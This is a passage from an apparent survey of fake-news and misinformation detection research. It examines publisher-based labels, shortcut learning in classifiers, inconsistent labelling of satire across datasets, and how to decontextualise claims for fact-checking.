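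### Labels for claims, articles and publishers

A fact-checker's verdict is the most exact kind of label because it applies to one claim that somebody has investigated. Researchers introduce errors when they apply that verdict to a whole article, as the Snopes pages show. Even an article that does repeat a false claim may be accurate in every other sentence.

Checking each article individually avoids the transfer, but it is slow and finds few fake articles. For one of their test sets, Torabi Asr and Taboada used 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election that experts had rated for BuzzFeed, and only 64 were mostly false. Human judgments also vary. Two annotators sorted the 312 Snopes pages by their relation to the claim and disagreed on 146, so a third had to decide.

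Labelling articles by publisher takes little enough work to cover a million of them, but the labels are wrong whenever an unreliable outlet prints a true story or a reliable one makes a mistake. Zhou and colleagues cite a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and resembled coverage on highly rated sites that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low rating.

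Torabi Asr and Taboada tested whether a classifier trained on publisher labels can judge individual articles. Their training data came from a collection of about 20,000 articles from eight sources, in which each article was labelled trusted, hoax, propaganda or satire according to its source. The classifier's F1 was 0.96 on the articles used for tuning and 0.75 on articles from websites not in the training data. On the BuzzFeed election articles, it most often chose "hoax", even for those that experts had rated mostly true. It labelled mostly true articles "trusted" only negligibly more often than mostly false ones.

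The classifier did better on the 145 Snopes articles that spread the claim being checked than on the BuzzFeed articles. Its "hoax" and "propaganda" labels were more clearly associated with false stories in the Snopes set, which covers many topics, whereas the BuzzFeed articles all concern one election. Torabi Asr and Taboada conclude that the classifier depends partly on topic and performs poorly when true and false articles discuss the same subject.

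Publisher labels can still be useful in training. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on another. They then repeated the experiment after adding about 408,000 publisher-labelled articles from NELA-GT-2019, the following year's edition of the NELA collection. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Without publisher-labelled articles | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
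| ISOT | FakeNewsNet | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| ISOT | Kaggle | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| FakeNewsNet | Kaggle | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Kaggle | ISOT | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| FakeNewsNet | ISOT | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The average gain was 27 points, while in-domain scores fell by less than one point. Kishi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of sources in NELA-GT-2019. The dataset covers 261 sources, so a classifier cannot succeed on it by learning one outlet's style.

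Part of the gain may come from the same shortcut on a larger scale. The highest scores are on ISOT, where the real articles all come from one reputable publisher, so a detector can do well just by recognising reputable publishers. On FakeNewsNet, which is mostly entertainment, the best accuracy with the added articles was 68%, less than a program would get by always answering "real". Varied training data also has limits. A BERT model trained only on NELA-GT-2019 scored 0.79 on other articles from that collection and 0.61 on the 2020 edition, which uses the same labelling rule but has 519 sources and more than twice the share of fakes.

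### Test sets that need facts

If classifiers rely on shortcuts, they should fail on statements that differ only in whether they are true. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two test sets of such statements from collections of questions and answers. They kept the correct answer to each question and had a language model, Llama 3, write a short, plausible wrong one. Grammar rules then turned the question and each answer into a statement, and a second program corrected the grammar. For example, one true statement is that people were last on the moon in December 1972, and its false counterpart would differ only in the date. True and false statements went through the same steps, so they should not differ in style. The two sets, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, each have 500 true and 500 false statements.

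Wan and colleagues compared these with AntiVax, a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. BERT was 90.5% accurate on AntiVax, 58.5% on NQ-Misinfo and 54.5% on Streaming-Misinfo. They report a relative drop of 39.8% from AntiVax to Streaming-Misinfo, which equals 36 percentage points. With 200 test statements, 54.5% is indistinguishable from guessing. They trained BERT separately on each dataset, so the drop does not come from moving to a new source. It shows how poorly an article classifier performs when the wording contains no clues to whether a statement is true.

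Llama 3 and Mistral, both small models prompted without any training, scored between 50% and 59% on the two sets.

BERT scored 72.5% on a balanced sample of GossipCop, 18 points less than on the vaccine tweets in AntiVax. It may have done better on the tweets because their tone tends to match their labels, and not because medical claims are easier to check than entertainment stories. An automatic sentiment classifier rated 239 of the fake tweets negative and 62 positive, but 56 of the real ones negative and 223 positive. Leaving out the neutral tweets, a program that labelled negative tweets fake and positive ones real would be right 80% of the time. The best rule of this kind for GossipCop, which labels positive stories fake and negative ones real, would be right 59% of the time.

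In most datasets, the text of a claim also doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is true. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts read claims from 29 datasets and decide whether anyone could tell if they were true. All eight found that at least half of the claims could not be judged without searching for evidence. A classifier that labels such claims correctly must rely on memorised facts, luck or shortcuts. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparing detectors on these datasets may only identify "the best shortcut learner".

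### Rewriting the text to remove shortcuts

Wan and colleagues also added shortcuts by having Llama 3 rewrite the texts from 16 datasets, for example in simple or in complex words. Word choice matched the label perfectly in the training set, and they reversed the match in the test set. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.4%, so far below 50% that the model must have followed the word choice almost every time. No real dataset is likely to have such a complete reversal, so the result shows how readily a classifier adopts a shortcut but doesn't estimate how much accuracy it would lose in use.

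The proposed remedy is to have a language model rewrite every text again before both training and testing, by paraphrasing it, summarising its facts or making its tone neutral. When the shortcut was word choice, paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4%, compared with 78.1% without an added shortcut. When the shortcut was positive or negative sentiment, summarising worked best, but it raised accuracy only from 9.1% to 40.0%, which is still worse than guessing.

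Rewriting can also make detectors less accurate. Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 imitate writers of different ages and genders, which barely changed the texts and so added no strong shortcut. In those tests, using rewriting as a remedy lowered the accuracy of BERT and DeBERTa by one to five points, perhaps because it sometimes changes whether a text is true.

They tested the remedy on shortcuts they had added themselves, not on a new dataset. It would probably do little about the celebrity names in GossipCop, because a faithful summary of a rumour about Brad Pitt still has to name him.

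### Source and style as evidence

One reply is that source and style are legitimate evidence. A reader who knows that a website has invented stories before is right to distrust its next one. Torabi Asr and Taboada call their results on the Snopes articles encouraging because false stories often share the topics or language of suspicious publishers. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) criticises rumour datasets in which merging several sources has tied the source to the label. But its own detector uses each publisher's earlier posts to learn that publisher's writing style and stance on what is true.

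A publisher's reputation is useful evidence, but that does not justify guessing the publisher from the text. Software that has an article's web address can look up the publisher's record directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform can block sites on a list of unreliable sources, which leaves the classifier to deal with new or little-known sites. Memorising publishers does not help with these sites. A publisher's record also cannot separate true stories from false ones on a site that prints both.

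Whether a cue counts as evidence also depends on why it correlates with the label. A history of inventing stories is a fact about the publisher, so it remains true in another dataset. Brad Pitt's name predicts "fake" in GossipCop because a website chose to check rumours about him and Shu and colleagues took their real articles from elsewhere. A detector that has learned this association will tend to flag true gossip about him as fake. Because p(y|x) for his name depends on how Shu and colleagues collected the data, it can change even in another dataset about celebrities, which would be concept shift.

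## Satire: when the same article counts as both real and fake

One satirical article in the FakeVsSatire dataset begins "BREAKING: Bridge Collapse Claims Hillary Clinton, 14 Others". No such accident happened, but Dell'Oglio and colleagues count the article as real because satire is the "real" class in that dataset. It would be fake under other researchers' rules, so the label of a whole genre can depend on a choice by the researchers.

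### How satire differs from fabrication

Satirical and fabricated articles both report things that did not happen, but a satirist, unlike a fabricator, wants readers to notice that the story is invented. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) describes satire as a way to ridicule people or expose bad behaviour through humour, irony, exaggeration or parody. According to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020), the humour comes from telling a ridiculous story in a serious style, and readers realise the story is satire when they see that the events contradict common sense.

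Recognizing satire takes knowledge from outside the text. A reader who did not know that Clinton was alive could take the bridge story for ordinary news. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026), language models have to explain articles from The Onion and the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. A good explanation names the real event, person or phenomenon being satirized. In one version of the task, it also separates the surface account from the view of the implied author, the person readers imagine behind the narrator.

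Readers do make this mistake, and the survey warns that satire can then spread as misinformation. If somebody copies the bridge story word for word to a site that presents itself as a newspaper, the content is as false as before, but the person posting it now intends to deceive, and readers have lost the clue that the original site gave them. An article classifier receives the same text both times, so it has to give the same answer.

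### Three rules for one article

Golbeck and colleagues (2018) built FakeVsSatire from 283 fabricated and 203 satirical articles about politics. According to the survey of datasets in *Yesterday's News*, they took the articles from known fake news and satire sites, limited the number from each site and removed all ambiguous cases. Dell'Oglio and colleagues needed the same two labels for all ten of their datasets, so they labelled the fabricated articles in FakeVsSatire "fake" and the satire "real". In Horne, another of the ten, the "real" class includes both satire and accurate reporting.

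*Yesterday's News* uses the opposite rule. Its dataset, misinfo-general, takes its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check's publisher ratings and counts satire publishers as unreliable, along with conspiracy sites and propaganda outlets. If the bridge story came from one of these publishers, the dataset would label it "unreliable", along with everything else the publisher printed.

A third option is to give satire its own label. Media Bias/Fact Check has a category for publishers whose content is deliberately false for comic effect, but misinfo-general merges this category into "unreliable". Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts, also has a class for satire and parody, alongside classes such as misleading content and manipulated content. A separate label is the safest choice for a dataset because users can merge the classes later, but they can't recover the satire from a "real" class that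 also contains accurate news.

Moving from FakeVsSatire to misinfo-general is a very pure case of concept shift. The text of the bridge story stays the same, but its label changes from not fake to fake. A better language model cannot fix this, because the correct label depends on a rule that is not in the text.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested a DeBERTa-based detector on FakeVsSatire after leaving that dataset out of training. It labelled 87% of the satire fake, although the dataset counts satire as not fake. The detector in *Yesterday's News*, also based on DeBERTa, made the opposite error on a random split of misinfo-general, which counts satire as unreliable. Its estimated accuracy was 7% for left-leaning satire publishers and 14% for right-leaning ones, so it labelled roughly nine in ten of their articles reliable. Each detector would have been mostly right about satire under the other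 dataset's rule.

Training put little pressure on the second detector to learn its dataset's rule for satire. Satire makes up at most 1.7% of the articles in any year of misinfo-general, so a model can misclassify nearly all of it and lose little overall accuracy.

### Finding the joke in the text

Early satire detectors relied on cues that researchers chose by hand. Rubin and colleagues (2016) looked for cues such as absurdity, grammatical patterns and punctuation, and gave the results to a support vector machine. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, put its F1 score on a small corpus at about 0.87. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* proposes using a language model to detect absurdity, on the grounds that a model trained on enough text has absorbed some of the knowledge that makes a story seem ridiculous.

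Absurdity helps distinguish satire from accurate news, but it is less helpful for distinguishing satire from fabricated news, which can also be absurd. Chhetri and colleagues report that baseline classifiers have generally been between the mid-70s and low 80s percent accurate on Golbeck and colleagues' dataset. They also report that the dataset's annotators had an agreement score of about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect, so people did not find every case obvious either.

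Chhetri and colleagues ran a much larger test of this second task. They took 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, half of them satire. The other half, which they call fake news, was 5,000 titles each from the misleading-content and manipulated-content classes. They trained ten pretrained language models on the titles and tested each on unseen titles. MiniLM, a compact model, was the most accurate at 87.6%, just ahead of RoBERTa at 87.4% and BERT at 87.2%. TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters compared with RoBERTa's 125 million, was the least accurate at 82.4%.

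They attribute the improvement over earlier results to their larger, balanced dataset and more careful testing. But the earlier results came from full articles by fake news and satire sites, and the new ones come from Reddit titles that average 83 characters, so the scores are not comparable. The "fake" half also represents fabricated news only loosely. Fakeddit contains images as well as text, and a post can be classed as manipulated content because of its picture even when its title contains nothing false.

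The smallest model scores only five points below the best one. By Zhou and colleagues' reasoning about FakeNewsNet, such a small gap suggests that the task may not require understanding. Chhetri and colleagues argue that their task is not trivial, since the larger models also misclassify many of the titles that the weaker models get wrong, which suggests that those titles are themselves ambiguous. They may both be right, if most titles are easy to sort by surface cues and the rest cannot be sorted from the title alone.

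People can still identify satirical headlines more accurately than classifiers can. In *SaRoCo* (2021), a study of Romanian news, ten people averaged about 87% accuracy at telling satirical headlines from regular ones. The best models did not exceed 68% on the same headlines and barely reached 73% with full articles. Both people and models missed satire more often than they mistook regular news for it.

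Those models are five years old, but newer ones also do poorly on short texts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tests models on sentences that mix languages. Without any training on the task, GPT-5 was right 61% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 59% and GPT-6.1 Sol 60%. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model, improved from 42% to 69% after training on labelled examples, beating all the GPT models. Single sentences provide little context and mixed languages add difficulty, so these scores probably understate how well current models recognise an English satirical article.

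### Humour or house style

Much satire comes from a few well-known sites, so a satire detector can take the same shortcut as a fake news detector and learn to recognize the publisher. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) tests this directly on German-language news. A support vector machine trained on a random 80% of the articles missed 42 of the 882 satirical articles in the remaining 20% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 11,892 regular ones, for an F1 score of 0.97.

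A second test used articles from two publishers missing from the training data, the satirical site Die Tagespresse and the regular newspaper Kleine Zeitung. The classifier's F1 score on these articles was 0.76. It found 75% of the satire, down from 95%, and flagged about 7% of the regular articles, up from 0.1%. The drop in F1 somewhat understates the loss, because satire made up 25% of the second test set but only 7% of the first, and a higher share of satire makes high precision easier to reach. The size of the loss may be specific to these two publishers, since the test included only one of each kind.

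The classifier therefore learned something about satire that carried over to a new site, but part of its near-perfect score came from features specific to the sites it was trained on. WISE has no comparable test. Chhetri and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of Reddit posts, which follow the conventions of the forums they appear in. They list the single dataset as a limitation and plan tests on other sources.

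Other researchers have designed their data or training to reduce detectors' reliance on signs of the publisher. *FreSaDa* (2021), a French dataset, takes its training and test articles from different publishers. It also describes work on German satire that used adversarial training, in which a network learns to detect satire while a second component is used to reduce its reliance on those signs. The results suggested that this helped the network focus on the language of satire.

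Using different publishers for training and testing does not remove every shortcut. In FreSaDa's training set, regular articles average about 530 tokens and satirical ones about 340. A classifier could use length as a cue, which would still work if the test publishers' satirical articles are also shorter.

Looking up the publisher works for sites that openly publish satire, just as it does for known unreliable sites. Claim verifiers also need this check because they can retrieve satire as evidence. A verifier that searched for reports of Clinton's death and found the bridge story would have a document that explicitly supports the claim. A list of satire sites would catch the original article, but not a copy on another site.

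### Right about the facts, wrong by the label

DeBERTa's score on FakeVsSatire fell from 0.78 to 0.60 when the dataset was left out of training, and the three general language models, used zero-shot, scored between 0.45 and 0.58. These low scores may overstate the models' mistakes, because a model that calls the bridge story fake is marked wrong under the dataset's rule, even though the events did not happen.

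The results for each class make it possible to score the detectors under both rules. The last column below counts satire as fake.

| Detector | Satire labelled fake | Fabricated news labelled fake | Accuracy, satire as "real" | Accuracy, satire as "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on FakeVsSatire | 17% | 74% | 78% | 50% |
| DeBERTa trained on the other nine datasets | 87% | 93% | 60% | 90% |
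| Llama3-8B, zero-shot | 99% | 98% | 58% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 99% | 98% | 57% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, zero-shot | 95% | 73% | 45% | 82% |
| A program that always answers "fake" | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

In the main results, Qwen3-32B scores 0.52 on FakeVsSatire and 0.57 on Fakes, the dataset about the war in Syria. The class results imply the reverse, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

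Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B called nearly everything in the dataset fake, so their scores of 57% and 58% reflect the share of fabricated articles. Counting satire as fake raises their scores to 98%, while the DeBERTa model that had learned the dataset's own rule drops to 50%. This test is limited, though, because the dataset then contains nothing real and a detector can score 100% by calling every article fake, as the last row shows.

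On the eight datasets without satire, Llama3-8B never labelled more than 16% of the real items fake. It labelled 43% of the "real" class fake on Horne, where that class includes some satire, and 99% on FakeVsSatire, where that class is all satire. The higher rates therefore came from something in the satire, not just from a general tendency to answer "fake".

The prompt also explains much of the models' failure on satire. The prompt given to Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B defined real news as factually accurate and fake news as news that may contain verifiably false information. Satire is fake by that definition, so the models were following their instructions when they labelled it "fake", but this counted as an error because the dataset labels satire "real". In a separate test, Dell'Oglio and colleagues added three satirical articles labelled "real" and three fabricated ones labelled "fake" to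 the prompt. Llama3-8B still labelled none of the satire in the test set "real", and Qwen3-32B labelled only 2% of it "real".

It is less certain whether the models used factual knowledge. The same prompt included an instruction to consider tone and described real news as objective in presentation, so an exaggerated style could have been enough for a verdict of "fake". Llama3-8B labelled nearly all the Syrian war reports real, which suggests that it relied on tone, because the fabricated reports are written soberly. Testing the models on true stories that sound absurd would separate the two explanations, since only a model that relies on tone should label them fake.

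The defence does not work for the DeBERTa model trained on the other nine datasets. When LIAR-PLUS or Cidii was left out of training, the model labelled 95% of that dataset's real items fake, and none of those were satire. Because the model labels most unfamiliar text fake, giving satire the same label doesn't show that it can recognise satire.

But DeBERTa could learn the dataset's rule from few examples. In the mixed test, its training data included 100 satirical and 100 fabricated articles from FakeVsSatire. It scored 0.78 on the rest of the dataset and labelled only 25% of the satire as fake. Because the training and test articles came from the same collection, it may have learned either the style of satire in general or the style of these particular sites.

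The errors that remain after training on the dataset are similar. The DeBERTa model trained only on FakeVsSatire classified the bridge story as fake with 98% confidence. Dell'Oglio and colleagues suggest that such articles borrow the style of sensational misinformation, starting with the word "BREAKING". A detector that relies on style will mistake satire for fake news if the satirist imitates it well.

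### Training without the satire

Conflicting rules for satire could also have distorted the rest of the comparison, because a detector trained on FakeVsSatire and Horne is taught to label some invented stories "real". Dell'Oglio and colleagues removed both datasets and repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test on the other eight. The methods ranked in the same order, with the general language models ahead of the trained ones. DeBERTa's average over the eight datasets changed by less than one point, although some of its individual scores rose or fell by around ten.

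The paper mentions two larger changes, both for logistic regression on word counts: a loss of about 20 points on ISOT and a gain of 15 on NDF, the dataset about the Notre-Dame fire. Both probably come from a copying error, because logistic regression has the same scores as BERT on all ten datasets in the main results. The per-class results imply that it actually scored about 0.53 on ISOT and 0.55 on NDF, close to the 0.52 and 0.57 it scored without the satire.

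The rerun is good evidence that the labelling of satire did not cause DeBERTa's losses on gossip and COVID-19 posts. It is weaker evidence about how much harm conflicting rules can do, because the two datasets supplied only about 1% of the training items, and only some of those were satire. The conflict would matter much more on a platform where satire is common. A detector that had properly learned misinfo-general's rule would flag all satire there, while one that had learned FakeVsSatire's rule would pass satirical stories that some readers believe.

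## Claims whose truth depends on who said them, when and where

A single sentence cut from its source can lose far more context than a reposted satirical article. A reader may not know who "they" are, when or where the speaker said it, which question it answered, or whether it was a joke or a quotation. An article classifier has the rest of the article, but a claim verifier can't search for evidence until a person or a program restores the missing details.

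### Two incomplete claims

Suppose that on 3 June a fan posts a photo of two actors and writes "they have called off the wedding". Someone else answers a question about a cholesterol drug with "the drug halves the risk". The table below fills in the details missing from each claim, in the same order. Both claims and the facts below are invented.

| Step | "They have called off the wedding" | "The drug halves the risk" |
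|---|---|---|
| Resolve the references | The two actors in the photo | The cholesterol drug, and the risk of a heart attack |
| Add the date | 3 June | Over five years of treatment |
| Name the people or population | The actors' own ceremony, planned for 14 June in Italy | Adults who have already had one heart attack |
| State the comparison | Cancelled, not postponed | 2% with the drug, 4% with a placebo |
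| Check | A joint statement of 1 June supports it | A clinical trial supports it |

A change to one detail can reverse either verdict. The two actors also play a couple on television, and their characters marry in the final episode, so the claim is false if "they" are the characters. The actors themselves change their minds and marry in August. A verifier that searches in September without the claim's date will find the wedding photos and may label false a claim that was true in June.

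The truth of the drug claim depends just as much on who takes the drug and what it is compared with. In a second trial, on healthy adults, the drug lowers the risk only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Patients on an older drug have a risk of 2.2%, so the new drug halves the risk compared with a placebo but barely improves on the older one.

Medical claims need context too, but the details they leave out are more predictable. Trial reports normally specify the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and length of follow-up, so a checker can look for the same items each time. For entertainment claims, no standard list would remind a checker to ask, for example, whether two actors also play a couple on screen.

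Predictable details can still be hard to supply. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they made sense alone. The workers found this harder for technical articles, such as those on medicine, than for articles on popular culture, because the technical ones require more background knowledge. Gossip posts may be harder than Wikipedia's popular culture articles, though, because they often don't explain who the celebrities are.

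### Recording the speaker and the date

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC to avoid claims such as "unemployment is rising", which nobody can check without knowing the country and the period. Annotators took the central claim from each fact-checking article and added the missing details from that article. They also recorded the speaker, the publisher, the date and the most relevant location.

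Some claims rest on unstated reasoning, which a checker can look for if they know who made the claim. For example, the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks was based on the reasoning that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. Evidence against the claim is hard to find without knowing this reasoning.

A claim's date determines which evidence counts. AVeriTeC's annotators used a search tool that showed only documents published before the claim. If they could not find the claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. A few days rarely matter for a claim about unemployment, but a celebrity couple can confirm or deny a rumour in that time.

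A claim verifier can also attach a time period to each claim, as *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) does. The system uses any date in the claim, converts phrases such as "three years ago" into dates, and gives a claim with no time expression the date on which the dataset's annotators checked it. Evidence supports the claim only if it covers the whole period. Zhuang gives the example "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone", which was once true but was false by 2024. A search that ignores the date can still find old pages that support this claim. Zhuang also tested the system with some of its parts removed and reports that dating the claims was important to its performance.

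The default date works only if the check follows soon after the claim. If somebody reposts a screenshot of the wedding post in September, the system will compare it with September's facts unless it can recover the original date. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes other ways to handle time, including ChronoFact, which arranges the events in the claim and the evidence on timelines.

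Time affects medical claims differently. Whether a drug halves a risk does not change between June and September, but the published evidence can. *VERIRAG* (2025) simulates changing evidence with four sets of papers. The first contains only papers that journals later retracted, the second adds papers that refute them, and the third adds later research on the same topics. The fourth leaves out the retracted papers. The correct label for each claim is the same in all four sets.

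For this reason, *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) recommends prioritizing recent publications. It cites a healthcare question-answering system whose F1 score rose as its evidence got newer. The same preference would harm a check of the wedding claim, because the newest reports are about the August marriage. A verifier tuned on medical claims could therefore do badly on gossip even if it found every relevant document.

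### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

Researchers call the repair of such sentences decontextualisation. In the definition by Choi and colleagues, a rewritten sentence *s′* is valid for a sentence *s* in a context *c* if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret *s′* without any context.
2. *s′* is true in exactly the circumstances in which *s* is true in *c*.

Typical edits replace "she" with a name, complete a partial name, or add a phrase such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival".

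The definition leaves out two things that fact-checkers need. It does not require the new sentence to preserve what the old one implied, so the point of a sarcastic remark can be lost. It also lets the rewrite rely on readers knowing when and where the author was writing, so "thus far" can stay. A valid rewrite of the wedding claim could name both actors and still lack the date.

Choi and colleagues trained T5-11B, a text-generating model, on 11,290 Wikipedia sentences. Two of the researchers judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites and 78.5% of the human annotators' rewrites to be sufficient and correct. The model often left out necessary edits. On the development set, it changed 59% of the sentences, while human annotators changed 76%.

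Prompting a newer model does not automatically give better results. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) had GPT-4o divide the text into short units, pick out the ambiguous ones, find the units that explain them and then rewrite the sentence. This method scored 0.499 on SARI, which compares a system's edits with those in human rewrites. A plain prompt scored 0.373, and the older T5-11B scored 0.522. Choi and colleagues warn that automatic measures often wrongly penalise longer rewrites, so these scores may underrate a model that adds the speaker or comparison a fact-checker needs.

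*Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) uses a more practical test, whether rewriting a sentence helps a search engine find evidence. Its program generates questions about the unclear parts of a sentence and answers them from the whole document. The rewriting model of Choi and colleagues then adds the answers to the sentence. The program changed only 21 of 149 sentences from AVeriTeC's source pages, but 17 of those 21 retrieved better evidence. Averaged over all 149, precision rose by about one percentage point, partly because most sentences stayed the same. Some of those may have needed edits that the rewriting model missed.

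### Turning a post into a claim

Many social media posts contain no sentence that states the claim clearly. Claim normalisation condenses a post into the short claim that a fact-checker would investigate. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) introduced this task with a dataset of over 6,000 posts. In 2025, 18 teams competed on it in 20 languages as part of the CheckThat! series.

*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) reports results in METEOR, which measures word overlap with the fact-checker's version on a scale from 0 to 1. The best English system scored 0.457, compared with 0.287 for the organisers' baseline. In the seven languages without training data, the best scores ranged from 0.134 for Korean to 0.526 for Telugu.

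Word overlap with a reference claim is a weak guide to whether a system has found the right claim, because some reference claims are faulty and a more faithful summary could easily score lower. In one post, someone complains that decades of research have produced no vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, and asks how a COVID-19 vaccine could take less than a year. The reference claim is that vaccines for HIV, colds and cancer should deter people from getting the COVID-19 vaccine. Read literally, this suggests that the other vaccines exist, which contradicts the post.

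Other reference claims contain details that nobody could get from the post's text. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Pramov, Ma and Patel, 2025) describes a post that urges people to share a video and repeats the Hindu phrase "Jai Shri Ram". The reference claim is that radio in Spain is broadcasting healing verses in Sanskrit during the pandemic. The fact-checker had presumably seen the video, but the competing systems received only the text.

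The system that Pramov and colleagues entered reused a stored claim when a test post closely resembled one in the training or development data. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new claim. The system came first in seven of the 13 languages with training data, but third to fifth in the seven languages without. Reusing old claims makes sense on a platform where people keep reposting the same rumour, but it doesn't help with a new one.

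### How often details change the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that a missing detail matters for fact-checking only if it changes the verdict. In one of their examples, a man on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulations. If the extracted claim omits the podcast and the topic, a verifier may find that he opposes healthcare regulation and call the claim false. By contrast, "the court" needs no explanation in a sentence about halting the Florida recount and securing Bush's presidency, because only one court fits.

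To measure the effect of missing context, researchers used four methods to extract claims from answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. For each claim, they also produced a version with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence on each version separately. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of the claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. In more than half of these cases, the evidence supported the extracted claim but not the version with more context. Some disagreements may come from the separate searches instead of the missing context. But chatbot answers consist mostly of complete sentences, so the share could be higher for social media posts.

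Adding context can also cause errors. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) describe a program that rewrote a statement that an album came out in 2018 to say that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out that year. A document that confirms the date but does not mention that the album is a compilation no longer fully supports the claim.

Gunjal and Durrett generated documents with such gaps on purpose. A simple rewriting prompt changed 13.4% of all claims from supported to unsupported, and a stricter prompt changed 3.9%. When they read the affected claims, they found unnecessary detail in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one, so about 10% and 2% of all claims had a real problem. These figures measure how often rewriting creates a risk in the generated documents, but real documents may not have the same gaps.

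Too little detail is also risky when people share a name. Gunjal and Durrett describe a claim that Ann Jansson won an athletics medal in 1986. The claim concerns a Swedish footballer, but evidence about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this mistake, but adding her birth date and club would rule out many useful documents.

A rewrite can also contain an error. In one example from their 2024 paper, Deng and colleagues replace "He" with "President Obama" in a sentence about "his 2008 State of the Union address", which George W. Bush gave. The source article may have made the mistake, but a verifier that receives only the new sentence cannot determine where the error came from. In tests of *Enoki* (2026), a system for finding false statements in chatbot answers, simple pronoun replacement raised F1 by 3.05 points on one dataset but slightly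 lowered the scores on two others, where sentences more often named their subjects already and wrong replacements added noise.

A claim extractor can avoid inventing details by refusing to guess what an unclear sentence means. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, drops a sentence if the context does not settle its meaning, and it puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized". Pramov and colleagues instead told their model always to give its best guess, which suits a competition that scores every answer. Many rumours are vague, however, and refusing to guess leaves the vaguest posts unchecked.

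People also disagree about what context a sentence needs and what it means. When crowdworkers judged whether a Wikipedia sentence could be rewritten to stand alone, their agreement score was only 0.30, compared with 0.51 for experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the CheckThat! data, the same post about Mike Pence appears twice with different reference claims. One is that he changed his Twitter banner to a photo of Biden and Harris, and the other adds that he unfollowed Trump. If he had changed the banner without unfollowing Trump, the first claim would be true and the second false.

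### Complete claims in training, fragments in use

Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared 18 earlier fact-checking datasets. Claims make sense without context in all six datasets where they were written for the dataset, but in none of the 12 that use real-world claims. SciFact is in the first group and PubHealth in the second, although both cover medical topics. A verifier trained on SciFact has therefore learned from claims that make sense without context, so applying it to real health rumours changes the form of the claims as well as their content.

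Part of this change is covariate shift, because pronouns, missing dates and half-finished sentences become more common. It can also be concept shift. In spring 2020, "unemployment is rising" was true in many countries, so a model trained on claims from that period could learn to associate those words with "true". A year later, unemployment was falling in many of the same places, so p(y|x) had changed for the same sentence. Adding the country and month would turn the sentence into two different claims, each with a stable label.

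The results of Usmanova and colleagues are consistent with informal claims being harder to verify, though they do not isolate the effect of wording. SANCTUARY, the best verifier they tested on SciFact, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on that dataset's expert-written claims and 0.31 on ClimateCheck's claims from social media. Its top five search results included 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck. However, ClimateCheck's collection of abstracts is 76 times as large and its claims are about climate rather than biomedicine, so wording may explain only a small part of the drop.

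Rewriting every fragment before checking it may not solve the problem, because the rewriting model can suffer from domain shift too. Choi and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia after finding in a pilot study that news reports were much harder to rewrite. They also considered social media posts difficult because these depend on specific social settings. Their model relies heavily on the Wikipedia page's title to work out what a sentence is about, and a post about a cancelled wedding has no such title.

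## Why celebrity and cultural claims need knowledge of the world

Rewriting a post can add both actors' names and the date, but somebody still has to find out whether the actors have called off their wedding. The website Gossip Cop did this kind of checking for twelve years. Its verdicts supplied the fake labels in the GossipCop dataset and helped Pérez-Rosas and colleagues sort the articles in the Celebrity dataset, so any weakness in its methods carried over into both.

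### How Gossip Cop checked a rumour

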